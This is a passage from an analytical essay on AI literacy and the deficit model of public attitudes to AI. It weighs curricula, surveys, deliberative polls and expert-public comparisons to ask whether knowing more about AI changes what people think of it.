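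The European framework is a mixed case. Lund and Teel's only reference for it is a World Economic Forum (2025) article about the draft, from which they took the phrase "ethical stewards" and attributed it to the framework. The final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), contains 19 competences for primary and secondary schools. At the advanced level, learners analyse how companies and institutions may build AI to serve particular interests, study how data centres affect different communities, and identify policies that would encourage responsible development. Rowe (2026), who announced the final version, says they should also learn that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice.

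This goes beyond careful consumption but doesn't extend to governance. One of the framework's four domains, "Shape AI", is about designing and improving systems. In one exercise, pupils consider a tool that predicts which library books will be in demand, and suggest changes to make it fairer and more useful. The exercise leaves out whether the library should buy the tool and who should decide, though a teacher could easily add these questions.

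Lund and Teel's explanation is weaker than their finding. They say the omission reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI literacy curricula, which are typically the ones that create AI systems. Yet none of the four frameworks they examined comes from an AI company. Companies can still influence a curriculum through money or advice, and UNESCO thanks a Chinese education company, TAL, for supporting its framework. But UNESCO's framework is also the most political of the four, and in it Miao and Shiohira complain that training by private companies tends to teach students to operate "profit-driven AI platforms".

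A curriculum can be narrow without following the deficit model. The newsletter The Slow AI says that AI literacy efforts closely follow the model, and cites UNESCO's lists of competences for students to acquire as an example. On the four-question test, UNESCO does say that students lack knowledge. But Miao and Shiohira do not blame students' attitudes on ignorance, and they want students to debate whether AI's harm to the climate outweighs its benefits. A student could finish that debate opposed to AI and still have done what the lesson required. The European AILit Framework comes slightly closer to the deficit model, because its website lists "anxiety and misconceptions" together as one barrier to AI literacy, as if misconceptions caused the anxiety.

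### Objections to the critics

One objection to this view is that judgements about who controls AI can rest on false beliefs. A woman might refuse to let a hospital use AI on her scans because she thinks the hospital will sell them to her insurer. If the hospital's contract forbids any such sale and auditors confirm that none has taken place, she no longer has that reason to refuse. Critics of the deficit model can fairly reply that she may have other reasons, and that she needs information about the contract, not about how the software reads a scan. Even so, missing information can explain concern about control. Public concern can therefore be both a judgement and a result of ignorance, and the objection succeeds against anyone who claims it is only a judgement.

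Data & Society reports that Americans are asking whether data centres raise their electricity bills and whether AI tutors help pupils learn. People need evidence to answer these questions, and a town's residents could vote the wrong way on a data centre because they had the wrong figures.

Another objection is that critical AI literacy has a deficit model of its own, because its teachers already know what people should conclude. This is true of some of the literature. In *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia discuss a 2023 British government survey in which people chose the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. The most common choices were AI taking jobs (45%), people losing creativity and problem-solving skills (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia fairly point out that environmental damage was not on the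 list. But they also connect the answers to misleading stories about AI, spread partly by marketing and lobbying, and warn that public opinion will probably stay tied to those stories unless AI literacy improves.

These critics are therefore explaining an attitude they dislike by a lack of knowledge, and expecting education to change it. A company that explained people's fear of surveillance the same way would rightly be criticised for treating concern as ignorance. The explanation also doesn't fit the facts very well. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a person can know a great deal about AI and still fear losing control of it. That fear is also awkward for the critics because someone who doubts that *anyone* will be able to control advanced AI may not be much reassured by a change in who owns it.

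The objection does not succeed against critical AI literacy as a whole. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia want civil society to help design Britain's literacy strategy, which leaves room to learn from others. Data & Society says that its programme will start from what workers, students and residents already know. It assumes that they lack knowledge of civic procedures, which is probably true of most people, but it need not assume anything about why they like or dislike AI. The test will be how Data & Society responds if residents complete a workshop and then speak in favour of a data centre at a planning meeting. It will be teaching people to take part if it counts that as a success, but it will have adopted the deficit model if it concludes that they have fallen for the industry's publicity.

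Lund and Teel face a similar test. They want people to be able to resist the assumptions built into AI systems, but some people will examine those assumptions and find them acceptable. A bookkeeper might look into who made her accounting software, what it does with her clients' data and which rules apply to it, then go back to using it to save time. She has made an informed choice, so she should count as an agent, but an observer who saw only how she used the software would take her for a consumer. Teachers would have to assess her reasons, which is harder than checking whether she has become more critical.

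The third objection is that one could accuse any teaching of relying on the deficit model. A swimming instructor assumes that children can't swim, and a chemistry teacher decides what to teach without consulting pupils. This answers critics who object only because experts have decided what a course should contain, as The Slow AI does with UNESCO's list of competences. It doesn't answer critics who object when a course attributes people's attitudes to a lack of understanding, because a swimming instructor doesn't assume that children who prefer another sport do so out of ignorance.

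Critics also have little evidence that their own kind of teaching works. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a study in which a media literacy programme increased teenagers' intention to take part in civic life, and suppose that AI literacy might do the same. They also mention two British victories over algorithms: the Home Office dropped a discriminatory one, and the government abandoned another that had graded school-leavers during the pandemic. They do not show that AI literacy teaching led to either, and the school-leavers had a strong reason to object as soon as they received their results.

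Finally, distrust can be mistaken. Imagine a council that once secretly passed records from its traffic cameras to a debt collector. Ten years later, under new management, it wants to fit cameras to its bin lorries so that AI can find potholes. An independent auditor has confirmed that the system deletes every image within a minute, but residents who remember the scandal refuse to believe it. Their suspicion is understandable, but they are wrong, and they will have worse roads because of it. Some of the Cumbrian farmers likewise suspected the government of knowing things it almost certainly did not.

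This objection shows that public distrust is not always a sound judgement, but it also supports the critics' view of what would help. A lecture on how AI recognises potholes would be useless to these residents, because they have never doubted that it can. The council could instead let them choose the next auditor, and agree in advance to remove the cameras if that auditor finds a single stored image.

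## Whether knowing more about AI changes what people think of it

If people fear AI because they do not understand it, those who know more should be less afraid and more willing to use it. If people are calm because they do not know the dangers, those who know more should be more worried. If people judge AI mainly by the organisations behind it, knowing how the technology works should make little difference. Researchers have tested these predictions by comparing the opinions of people who know more and less about AI, and by asking people's opinions before and after informing them about it.

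### Knowledge and confidence

Many surveys measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know, so the answers partly reflect confidence. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day without checking its answers may say she understands AI well, while a programmer who has spent months finding a chatbot's errors may say he understands only some of it. A test with right and wrong answers avoids this problem and can show how much people have left to learn. In *AI Everywhere, Literacy Nowhere*, Miller, Finney and colleagues (2026) tested 3,709 incoming college students on generative AI, and the students' average score was 63%.

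How AI literacy is measured can greatly change the result. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of 25,251 university students. The overall correlation between AI literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task, was 0.495, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.42 and 0.57. The correlation was 0.52 in the 21 studies that used dedicated AI literacy scales, which generally ask students to rate themselves, and 0.14 in the one study that used an established objective test. Squaring these correlations shows that about 27% of the variation in students' self-efficacy is associated with literacy as measured by the dedicated scales, and 2% with literacy as measured by the test.

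Wan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 for three studies whose researchers wrote or combined their own self-rating scales. This figure probably exaggerates how much the choice of scale matters. The correlation and its margin of error are identical to those for the three studies of students' confidence in their creativity, so these are probably the same studies, and the focus on creativity may explain the high correlation.

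A single study with an objective test is weak evidence, and self-efficacy isn't an attitude to AI, since a student can be sure that she uses AI well and still dislike it. But the gap between 0.52 and 0.14 is a reason for caution about any survey in which people who say they understand AI also say they like it, because the survey may show only that confident people like AI.

### Seven studies of AI literacy and willingness to use AI

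Most people expect those who know more about AI to be more enthusiastic about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, to guess the relationship. Between 64% and 74% of each group thought that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

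The seven studies mostly found the opposite. Six measured people's knowledge with one of two multiple-choice tests. The researchers wrote the longer test, which has 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and which rules apply. They had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT draft the other, which has 17 questions, one for each skill on a published list of AI competencies. The remaining study compared countries by an index of AI jobs, programming activity and coursework.

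| Study | Participants | Measure of AI literacy | Measure of willingness to use AI | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | National index | Percentage agreeing with four mostly favourable statements about AI products | −8.80 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | How far they would use AI for four writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17 questions | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
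| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | Agreement with the four statements from Study 1 (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7, human qualities needed | 1,006 consumers, split between the two versions | 17 questions | Preference for AI over a human for ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 |
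| 7, human qualities not needed | As above | 17 questions | As above | +0.08 |

In Studies 2 to 7, the coefficient is the average difference in scale points for each additional correct answer. Study 1 used the logarithm of the national index, so its coefficient is the difference in agreement between two countries when one scored twice as high as the other. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in the higher-scoring country, or about four points lower after allowing for life expectancy, education and income. Study 1 is also the weakest evidence about individuals, because a country with many AI engineers might have a sceptical public for reasons unrelated to what either group knows about AI.

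Study 5 is the most useful for the dispute about fear, because it measured fear separately from willingness to adopt AI products. To measure fear, it asked participants how much they agreed with four statements, such as that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. On average, a participant who answered 15 of the 17 questions correctly would score about 0.45 points lower on fear, on a seven-point scale, than one who answered 10 (5 × 0.09), and about 0.2 points lower on willingness (5 × 0.04). These differences are modest, since a gap of five answers is more than twice the standard deviation of the scores. They are also quite uncertain. The difference in fear could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.65 points, and the difference in willingness from 0.05 to 0.35.

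These figures describe differences between people. Tully and colleagues didn't teach the participants anything, so we can't infer that the first participant would become 0.45 points less afraid if she took a course and then got 15 answers right. Another factor, such as her job, might explain both her score and her fear.

With that caution, Study 5 partly supports the view that people fear AI because they do not understand it. People who knew less were more afraid of AI but also more willing to adopt it. A ministry that taught people about AI to increase adoption might therefore reduce their fear without achieving that aim.

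The people who knew most were the least afraid, which counts against the view that people are calm because they are ignorant. Campaigners could fairly reply that the test covered general knowledge of AI, so someone could get full marks without ever hearing why some researchers fear extinction. Kahan and colleagues' study of climate change had the same limitation.

### AI as magic

Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. Suppose a program predicts which jokes an audience will find funny. Someone who doesn't know how it works may imagine that it has a sense of humour and be amazed. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in earlier jokes and ratings will be less impressed. In Study 5, people who answered five more questions about AI correctly scored about 0.65 points lower on seeing AI as magical and 0.7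 points lower on feeling awe. Awe could also explain why people who knew less about AI were both keener on it and more afraid of it, since amazing things can also be frightening.

Study 7 tested this explanation by varying the tasks. Half of the participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other half considered tasks in the same fields that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. If AI appeals to less knowledgeable people because it seems magical, that appeal should disappear for tasks that don't seem magical. Instead, the relationship reversed for those tasks. Five more correct answers were associated with a preference for AI that was 0.6 points weaker for tasks that seem to need human qualities and 0.4 points stronger for the others.

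The people who knew more about AI therefore distinguished more sharply between tasks rather than simply opposing it, which is part of what an AI literacy course ought to teach. The study doesn't show whether their distinctions were right, because it measured preferences, not whether people or AI would do each task better.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people with lower AI literacy and promoting an "aura of magic" around it, though they add that companies should not exploit these customers. They also warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, whereas the US government hopes that demystifying it will make people more curious and confident. If Tully and colleagues are right, a government that cared only about adoption would do better not to teach people about AI. Governments that also want people to be competent will have to accept that some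 may use AI less once they understand it.

### How far the finding extends

The data are old by the standards of AI. Pollsters collected the opinions in Study 1 in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The students in Study 2 judged a sample of writing by an early version of ChatGPT. People who now leave an AI agent to do a day's work have different reasons for enthusiasm or fear. Tully and colleagues say that better AI and changing norms could alter the relationship.

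*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows the claim even for the older tools. It reanalyses the data from Study 3, which had averaged people's use of five kinds of AI tool. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the original result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. For the other four kinds, a literacy score one standard deviation higher was associated with 32% lower odds of having used the tool at all. For writing assistants, the difference was small and not statistically significant, and literacy was not significantly related to how often people used them either. When he adjusted instead for the characteristics that Tully and colleagues had chosen, people with higher scores did use writing assistants significantly less often, but the difference in whether they had used them at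 all was still not significant. The result for chatbots therefore depends partly on which characteristics are adjusted for, and analysts could reasonably disagree about that choice.

Inouzhe Valdes points out that mistakes in reported use could bias the results if they are related to literacy. Careless answers could cause this. For each of the four less familiar kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of participants said they had never used it, so somebody clicking at random would score low on the literacy test and also report using several tools they had never opened. Tully and colleagues turned away people who failed an attention check at the start, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

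His paper reanalyses existing data and has no new participants. Other surveys give some idea of how general the pattern is, and several found that people who knew more about AI were more favourable to it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen review this work in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). In German studies by Said and colleagues, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. Horowitz and colleagues found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of self-driving cars and surgery by AI, but not of autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that graduate students of computer science or analytics were more positive about AI than the American public. This last comparison is the least informative, because people who dislike AI are less likely to spend years studying it.

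These results conflict with those of Tully and colleagues on willingness to use AI, but not on fear. In both Study 5 and Said and colleagues' research, people who knew more about AI found it less threatening. So far, knowledge of AI has been linked more consistently to lower fear than to greater willingness to use it. The result for weapons shows that knowing about a technology need not make people favour every use of it.

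*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of EU rules, but this did not lead directly to support for regulation. Their support depended more on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

### Who approves of AI in China

China's national survey of scientific literacy, which covers people aged 18 to 69, now includes questions on AI. In figures that Yan and Hu published on 3 December 2026, only 12.5% of respondents said they knew AI fairly well or very well, yet 83.2% were confident about its development in China. At least seven in ten respondents were therefore confident without claiming to know AI well.

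Comparisons by age and by place of residence do not fit the idea that ignorance about AI makes people hostile to it. Older people reported knowing the least, with 33.2% of those over 60 saying they knew nothing at all about AI, but 34.2% of them strongly agreed that it was a good thing, compared with 19.9% of young people. Rural residents were more likely than urban residents to say they knew nothing (22.0% against 8.3%), and also more likely to be very confident in the country's AI development (50.8% against 44.0%).

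Officials fit the deficit model, with 32.7% saying they understood AI and 46.2% strongly in favour of adopting it widely. Yan and Hu describe them as the most knowledgeable group, although a larger share of students, 36.9%, said they understood AI. Students were less certain about AI's effects, and 51.1% took a neutral position on whether it would replace jobs. Among industrial workers, 13.4% said they understood AI. They were the group most likely to strongly oppose its adoption, but only 5.1% did so.

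Approval was therefore high among people who claimed either little or a lot of knowledge. We should not make too much of the shape of this pattern, because the published figures come from different questions: whether AI is a good thing, whether people want it adopted everywhere, and whether they have confidence in their country. People's roles may also matter more than their knowledge. An official who carries out a national AI plan has reasons to support it that a factory worker does not.

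### When a little knowledge goes with confidence

Another possibility is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge are the most negative. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2020), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, looked for this in 84,469 interviews from 34 European countries between 1989 and 2005. Interviewers had read out 13 statements about science, and respondents could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The researchers treated wrong answers as a sign of overconfidence, because an overconfident person who is unsure will guess and often be wrong, while someone aware of the limits of their knowledge will say that they don't know.

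Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores. People who knew very little tended to admit it, and people who knew a lot made few mistakes. Negative attitudes to science also peaked in this middle group. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence* (2023) reports the same pattern in four large surveys spanning 30 years in Europe and the United States.

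Francisco and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that keeps part of the deficit model. They assume that scepticism falls steadily as knowledge rises, but that people express it only if they are confident enough to have an opinion. They estimate confidence as roughly −*k*² + 2*k* + 0.1, where *k* is the share of questions answered correctly. In the simplest version, scepticism is 1 − *k*, and the level of negative attitudes is scepticism multiplied by confidence. This gives 0.1 for someone who gets nothing right (1 × 0.1), about 0.43 for someone who gets half the answers right (0.5 × 0.85), and zero for someone who gets everything right.

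On this account, a short course might make people more negative about a subject by giving them the confidence to object before they know enough to see where they are wrong. The surveys do not show anyone changing in this way, because they compared different people at one time. Those with middling scores may differ from the others in many ways besides how much they know. Some people are also more inclined than others to say "don't know", whether the question is about a fact or an opinion.

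The surveys were about science in general, so the pattern may not hold for AI. Tully and colleagues' studies used straight-line statistical models, which would not have shown a peak in the middle. Some evidence comes from other specific technologies. According to *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, recent studies found that opponents of genetically modified food and of vaccines understood the science poorly but believed they understood it well. An AI survey could check for the same thing by including a knowledge test with a "don't know" option alongside its questions about attitudes.

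A company could easily misuse this finding to dismiss any critic who had taken an introductory course as overconfident and only slightly informed. But a critic with a middling test score can still be right, and a nurse doesn't need to know how an AI system was trained to object that it wastes her time.

### What happens when people are taught about AI

In randomised experiments, the information researchers give people determines which way their opinions of AI change. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, while messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. These experiments show that opinions about AI can change, which is accepted both by those who think learning about AI makes people more afraid and by those who think it calms them. But because each experiment gave people one-sided information, the results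 do not show what people would think after hearing a fair account of both sides.

Some evaluations of AI courses have found that students like AI better afterwards. *Fostering AI literacy in pre-service teachers* (2025) describes an eight-hour session for trainee primary school teachers at Mondragon University in Spain. Questionnaires before and after the session showed statistically significant improvements in the trainees' awareness of AI and their attitude to it. Their trust in AI also rose, but not significantly. They became more aware of concerns such as human supervision and, above all, privacy.

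This study had no comparison group, and the trainees were specialising in digital innovation, so they were probably already interested in technology. They may also have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. If the changes were real, they support the view that learning about AI makes people more favourable to it, but they also show that it can make people more demanding. The questionnaire had originally measured trust in the institutions that govern AI. A lesson on how AI works teaches people little about those institutions, so it would not be surprising if trust changed less than attitude.

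### Deliberative polls

The best evidence about balanced information comes from deliberative polls. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, then give participants briefing materials with arguments for and against various proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part, so the organisers can tell whether opinions would have changed anyway.

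Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports results from three rounds of such polls, which it ran with Meta. The 2023 round was about chatbots and had 1,545 participants in four countries (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). The 2024 round was about AI agents. The 2025 round was about AI glasses and other wearable devices and had 319 participants, all in the United States. The table shows the percentage of each sample who thought AI had positive effects on their lives.

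| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
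| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose in all ten samples, by an average of 7.6 points. This is the strongest support so far for the view that people who learn more about AI come to like it more. It also counts against the idea that a few hours of balanced discussion would alarm a calm public, although the polls were about everyday products, not extinction.

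The true effect may be smaller. The lab's 2026 report does not give the change in the control groups' answers to this question. Taking part also helped undecided people make up their minds. On most of the questions about AI glasses, the share with no opinion fell by five to ten points, which can raise both support and opposition. For example, support for glasses that decide what to record but ask permission first rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, while opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%, and the average rating barely moved. The increases in the table may also be partly due to undecided people forming opinions.

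Meta also has a commercial interest in what people think of AI glasses. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and most participants thought the discussion platform tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. But 20% agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

Events outside the polls seem to have mattered more than the deliberation. In the United States, the share of participants who were positive before deliberating fell from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. Deliberation raised the 2025 share by nine points, which still left it below the 2023 starting level. The comparison is rough because the two samples were different and discussed different products, but it suggests that other events could outweigh any support gained by informing the public.

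### More positive about AI, and more in favour of rules

The American participants in 2025 became more positive about AI's effect on their lives, but their support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and opposition rose from 47.9% to 64.5%. Opposition to glasses that determine when to record without involving the wearer rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The share who wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people could use the glasses there rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. But support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses at home and in other private places also rose, from 70.3% to 83.5%.

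These participants saw more benefit in AI and also objected more strongly to particular ways of using it, which fits neither version of the deficit model well. A company might expect informed people to stop worrying and accept the product as it is, and a campaigner might expect them to turn against it. Someone might instead conclude that AI glasses would help her deaf brother follow a conversation and that nobody should be able to record strangers with them on a bus. A survey that asked only whether she was "for or against AI" would not capture both conclusions.

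The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also tested participants' knowledge, and the results make it doubtful that learning how AI works changed their minds. Participants got much better at definitions. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what a hallucination was rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But the share who could say how AI models learn rose only from 40.0% to 47.2%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use hardly changed, from 12.0% to 13.4%. Participants more likely responded to what they had heard about uses and risks, or to each other's arguments.

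Another poll supports the idea that specific uses matter. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the research centre that houses the lab, Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll with a control group. Participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about concrete uses. Because the poll had a control group, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the table above. The result also suggests that a public body wanting informed opinions on a particular use, such as software that helps to assess benefit claims, should explain that software rather than AI in general.

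People's support may also depend on what they are offered. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 poll on AI agents with 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these too if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Even if a bank explained its AI agent perfectly, a customer with this view would still want to approve its actions, so the bank would have to build in that step.

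## Whether experts and the public disagree about facts, values or trust

Suppose a hospital wants AI to read its night-time X-rays without a radiologist, and a nurse objects. She may believe the software misses one fracture in ten when it actually misses one in fifty. She may know the true figure but think a person should look at every scan. Or she may doubt that the hospital would tell anyone if the software got worse. Telling her the error rate would address the first objection but not the other two.

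Experts and the public could disagree about facts, what matters, or whom to believe. If they disagreed only about facts, and the experts were right, information could close the gap. Surveys using the same questions for both groups show a mixture of all three, and much of the disagreement about facts concerns the future, which experts may also get wrong.

### Optimism about AI and doubts about oversight

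In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, weighted to represent the population, and 1,013 AI experts found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The table gives some of the results from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
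| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

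Experts and the public differ greatly on whether AI will do good, but they have similar views on bias, false information and regulation. If people wanted more regulation because they did not understand AI, we would expect experts to want much less.

Whether experts or the public are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs depends on the occupation. About three quarters of each group expect AI to reduce the number of cashiers, but 62% of experts expect fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public is more likely than experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. A campaign to bring public opinion into line with expert opinion would have to increase concern about truck drivers' jobs while reducing concern about teachers' jobs. It would also have to assume that people who present papers at AI conferences can predict employment in trucking, which depends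 on insurers, regulators and freight prices as well as software.

Experts also disagree among themselves in ways that knowledge is unlikely to explain. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still far above the public's 17%, but the expert figure depends partly on who becomes an expert and who answers the survey.

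The difference over human connection may be about values. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which Americans chose between two statements about AI taking over people's tasks. In the survey, 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose, and 36% that it would free us to find more. Both statements are predictions, but which one people choose depends on what they think makes a life worthwhile. A retired joiner who thinks that work gives people dignity would not change his mind if he learned how much faster a machine can make a table.

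### Similar views of the present, different views of 2030

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

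*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. The company polled 1,334 staff from all departments in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded these answers. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

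The answers also suggest that the typical American expects AI to have a large effect on the economy and the typical Anthropic employee expects an enormous one. The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, whereas the American economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year. These figures depend on the model as well as on the answers.

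This disagreement is about facts, but nobody can yet check who is right. Staff use the newest models every day, which may help them see what is coming. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. But writing software at an AI company is unusually well suited to AI, and a care worker who washes and dresses people could be right to expect less from it.

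Convincing the public that the staff's forecasts are right might also make people more worried, so it would not help a company that wanted to calm them. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. An office manager who came to believe that AI could do most of her job by 2030 might therefore both admire and fear the technology more.

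### How much weight each group gives to risk

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how risky and useful people think AI is from how much each judgement affects their overall opinion of it. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. For each scenario, they rated how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

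On a scale from −1 to +1, these formulas best predicted a person's overall rating of AI:

- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit (0.361 ÷ 0.703 = 0.51), while experts give risk a little under a third as much weight as benefit (0.195 ÷ 0.623 = 0.31).

Suppose both groups rate a system that decides which emergency callers get an ambulance first, and both put its risk at 1, the highest possible, and its benefit at 0.5. The public's overall rating would be −0.036 − 0.361 + 0.352, or about −0.05. The experts' would be −0.101 − 0.195 + 0.312, or about +0.02. The public would be slightly against the system and the experts slightly in favour, despite agreeing on its risk and benefit. More information about the system would not remove this disagreement unless it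 changed somebody's ratings.

But such cases seem to be rare. For a system with the highest possible risk, the public's formula gives a positive result if the benefit is above 0.56, and the experts' formula does if it is above 0.48. The groups would reach opposite verdicts only if the benefit fell between these figures. At a risk of 0.5, the two thresholds are almost the same, because the experts' formula starts from a lower baseline, which offsets the smaller weight they give to risk.

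The same formulas show that nearly all of the gap in average opinion comes from how risky and how useful each group thinks AI is. The public's average rating of AI was −0.20 and the experts' was −0.04. If the public kept its own ratings of risk and benefit but used the experts' formula, its average would still be −0.20. If it kept its own formula but adopted the experts' ratings, its average would rise to about zero. The groups do weigh risks differently, as Brauner and colleagues stress, but this contributes little to the gap.

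The ratings are not purely factual, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that information could close the gap. The question was about personal risk, which differs from person to person. A professor with a permanent post and a call-centre worker could give different answers about AI in the workplace and both be right. Ratings of usefulness also depend on what people want.

Ratings of the scenario in which AI "destroys many jobs" show how hard it is to separate facts from values. Experts thought the scenario somewhat more likely than the public did, and the two groups rated its personal risk almost the same (0.46 and 0.49). But experts rated the outcome as neutral overall (+0.03), while the public rated it as bad (−0.34). The public may value work more, or experts may be predicting, perhaps wrongly, that people who lose their jobs will find better ones. Only about 25 experts rated each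 scenario, so the exact figures for any single scenario are uncertain.

Across all 71 scenarios, experts and the public largely agreed about which outcomes would be better or worse. Their average ratings correlated at 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood. Experts were sometimes more negative than the public. For example, they rated AI that supervises people's private lives at −0.67, while the public rated it at −0.51.

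The formulas leave out much that matters in a real decision. They do not distinguish a risk someone chooses from one an employer imposes, or account for whether the person who bears the risk also benefits. Under the formulas, enough benefit can make up for any risk, but a patient might refuse to let AI decide about her life support however well it performed. The formulas also have no term for trust. A driver may rate a self-driving car as risky because he has read about its brakes or because he thinks its manufacturer hides accidents, and the number would be the same either way.

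We also can't be sure that people judge risks and benefits before forming an opinion of AI. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, and this correlation was stronger among them (−0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Some people may dislike AI and answer every question accordingly. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask for people's reasons, and that short imaginary scenarios capture feelings more than careful thought.

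### Trust in AI companies

Polls in 2026 suggest that many Americans are unhappy with the direction of AI. In an October poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). An index of opinion about AI based on more than 7,300 adults stood at 42 out of 100 the same month, where a score below 50 is more negative than positive. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. They may therefore accept much of what companies say about growth but expect other people to benefit from it.

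Concern also varies with politics. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Differences in knowledge of AI are unlikely to explain all of this gap. Values and trust in particular leaders are more likely explanations, though the poll does not test them.

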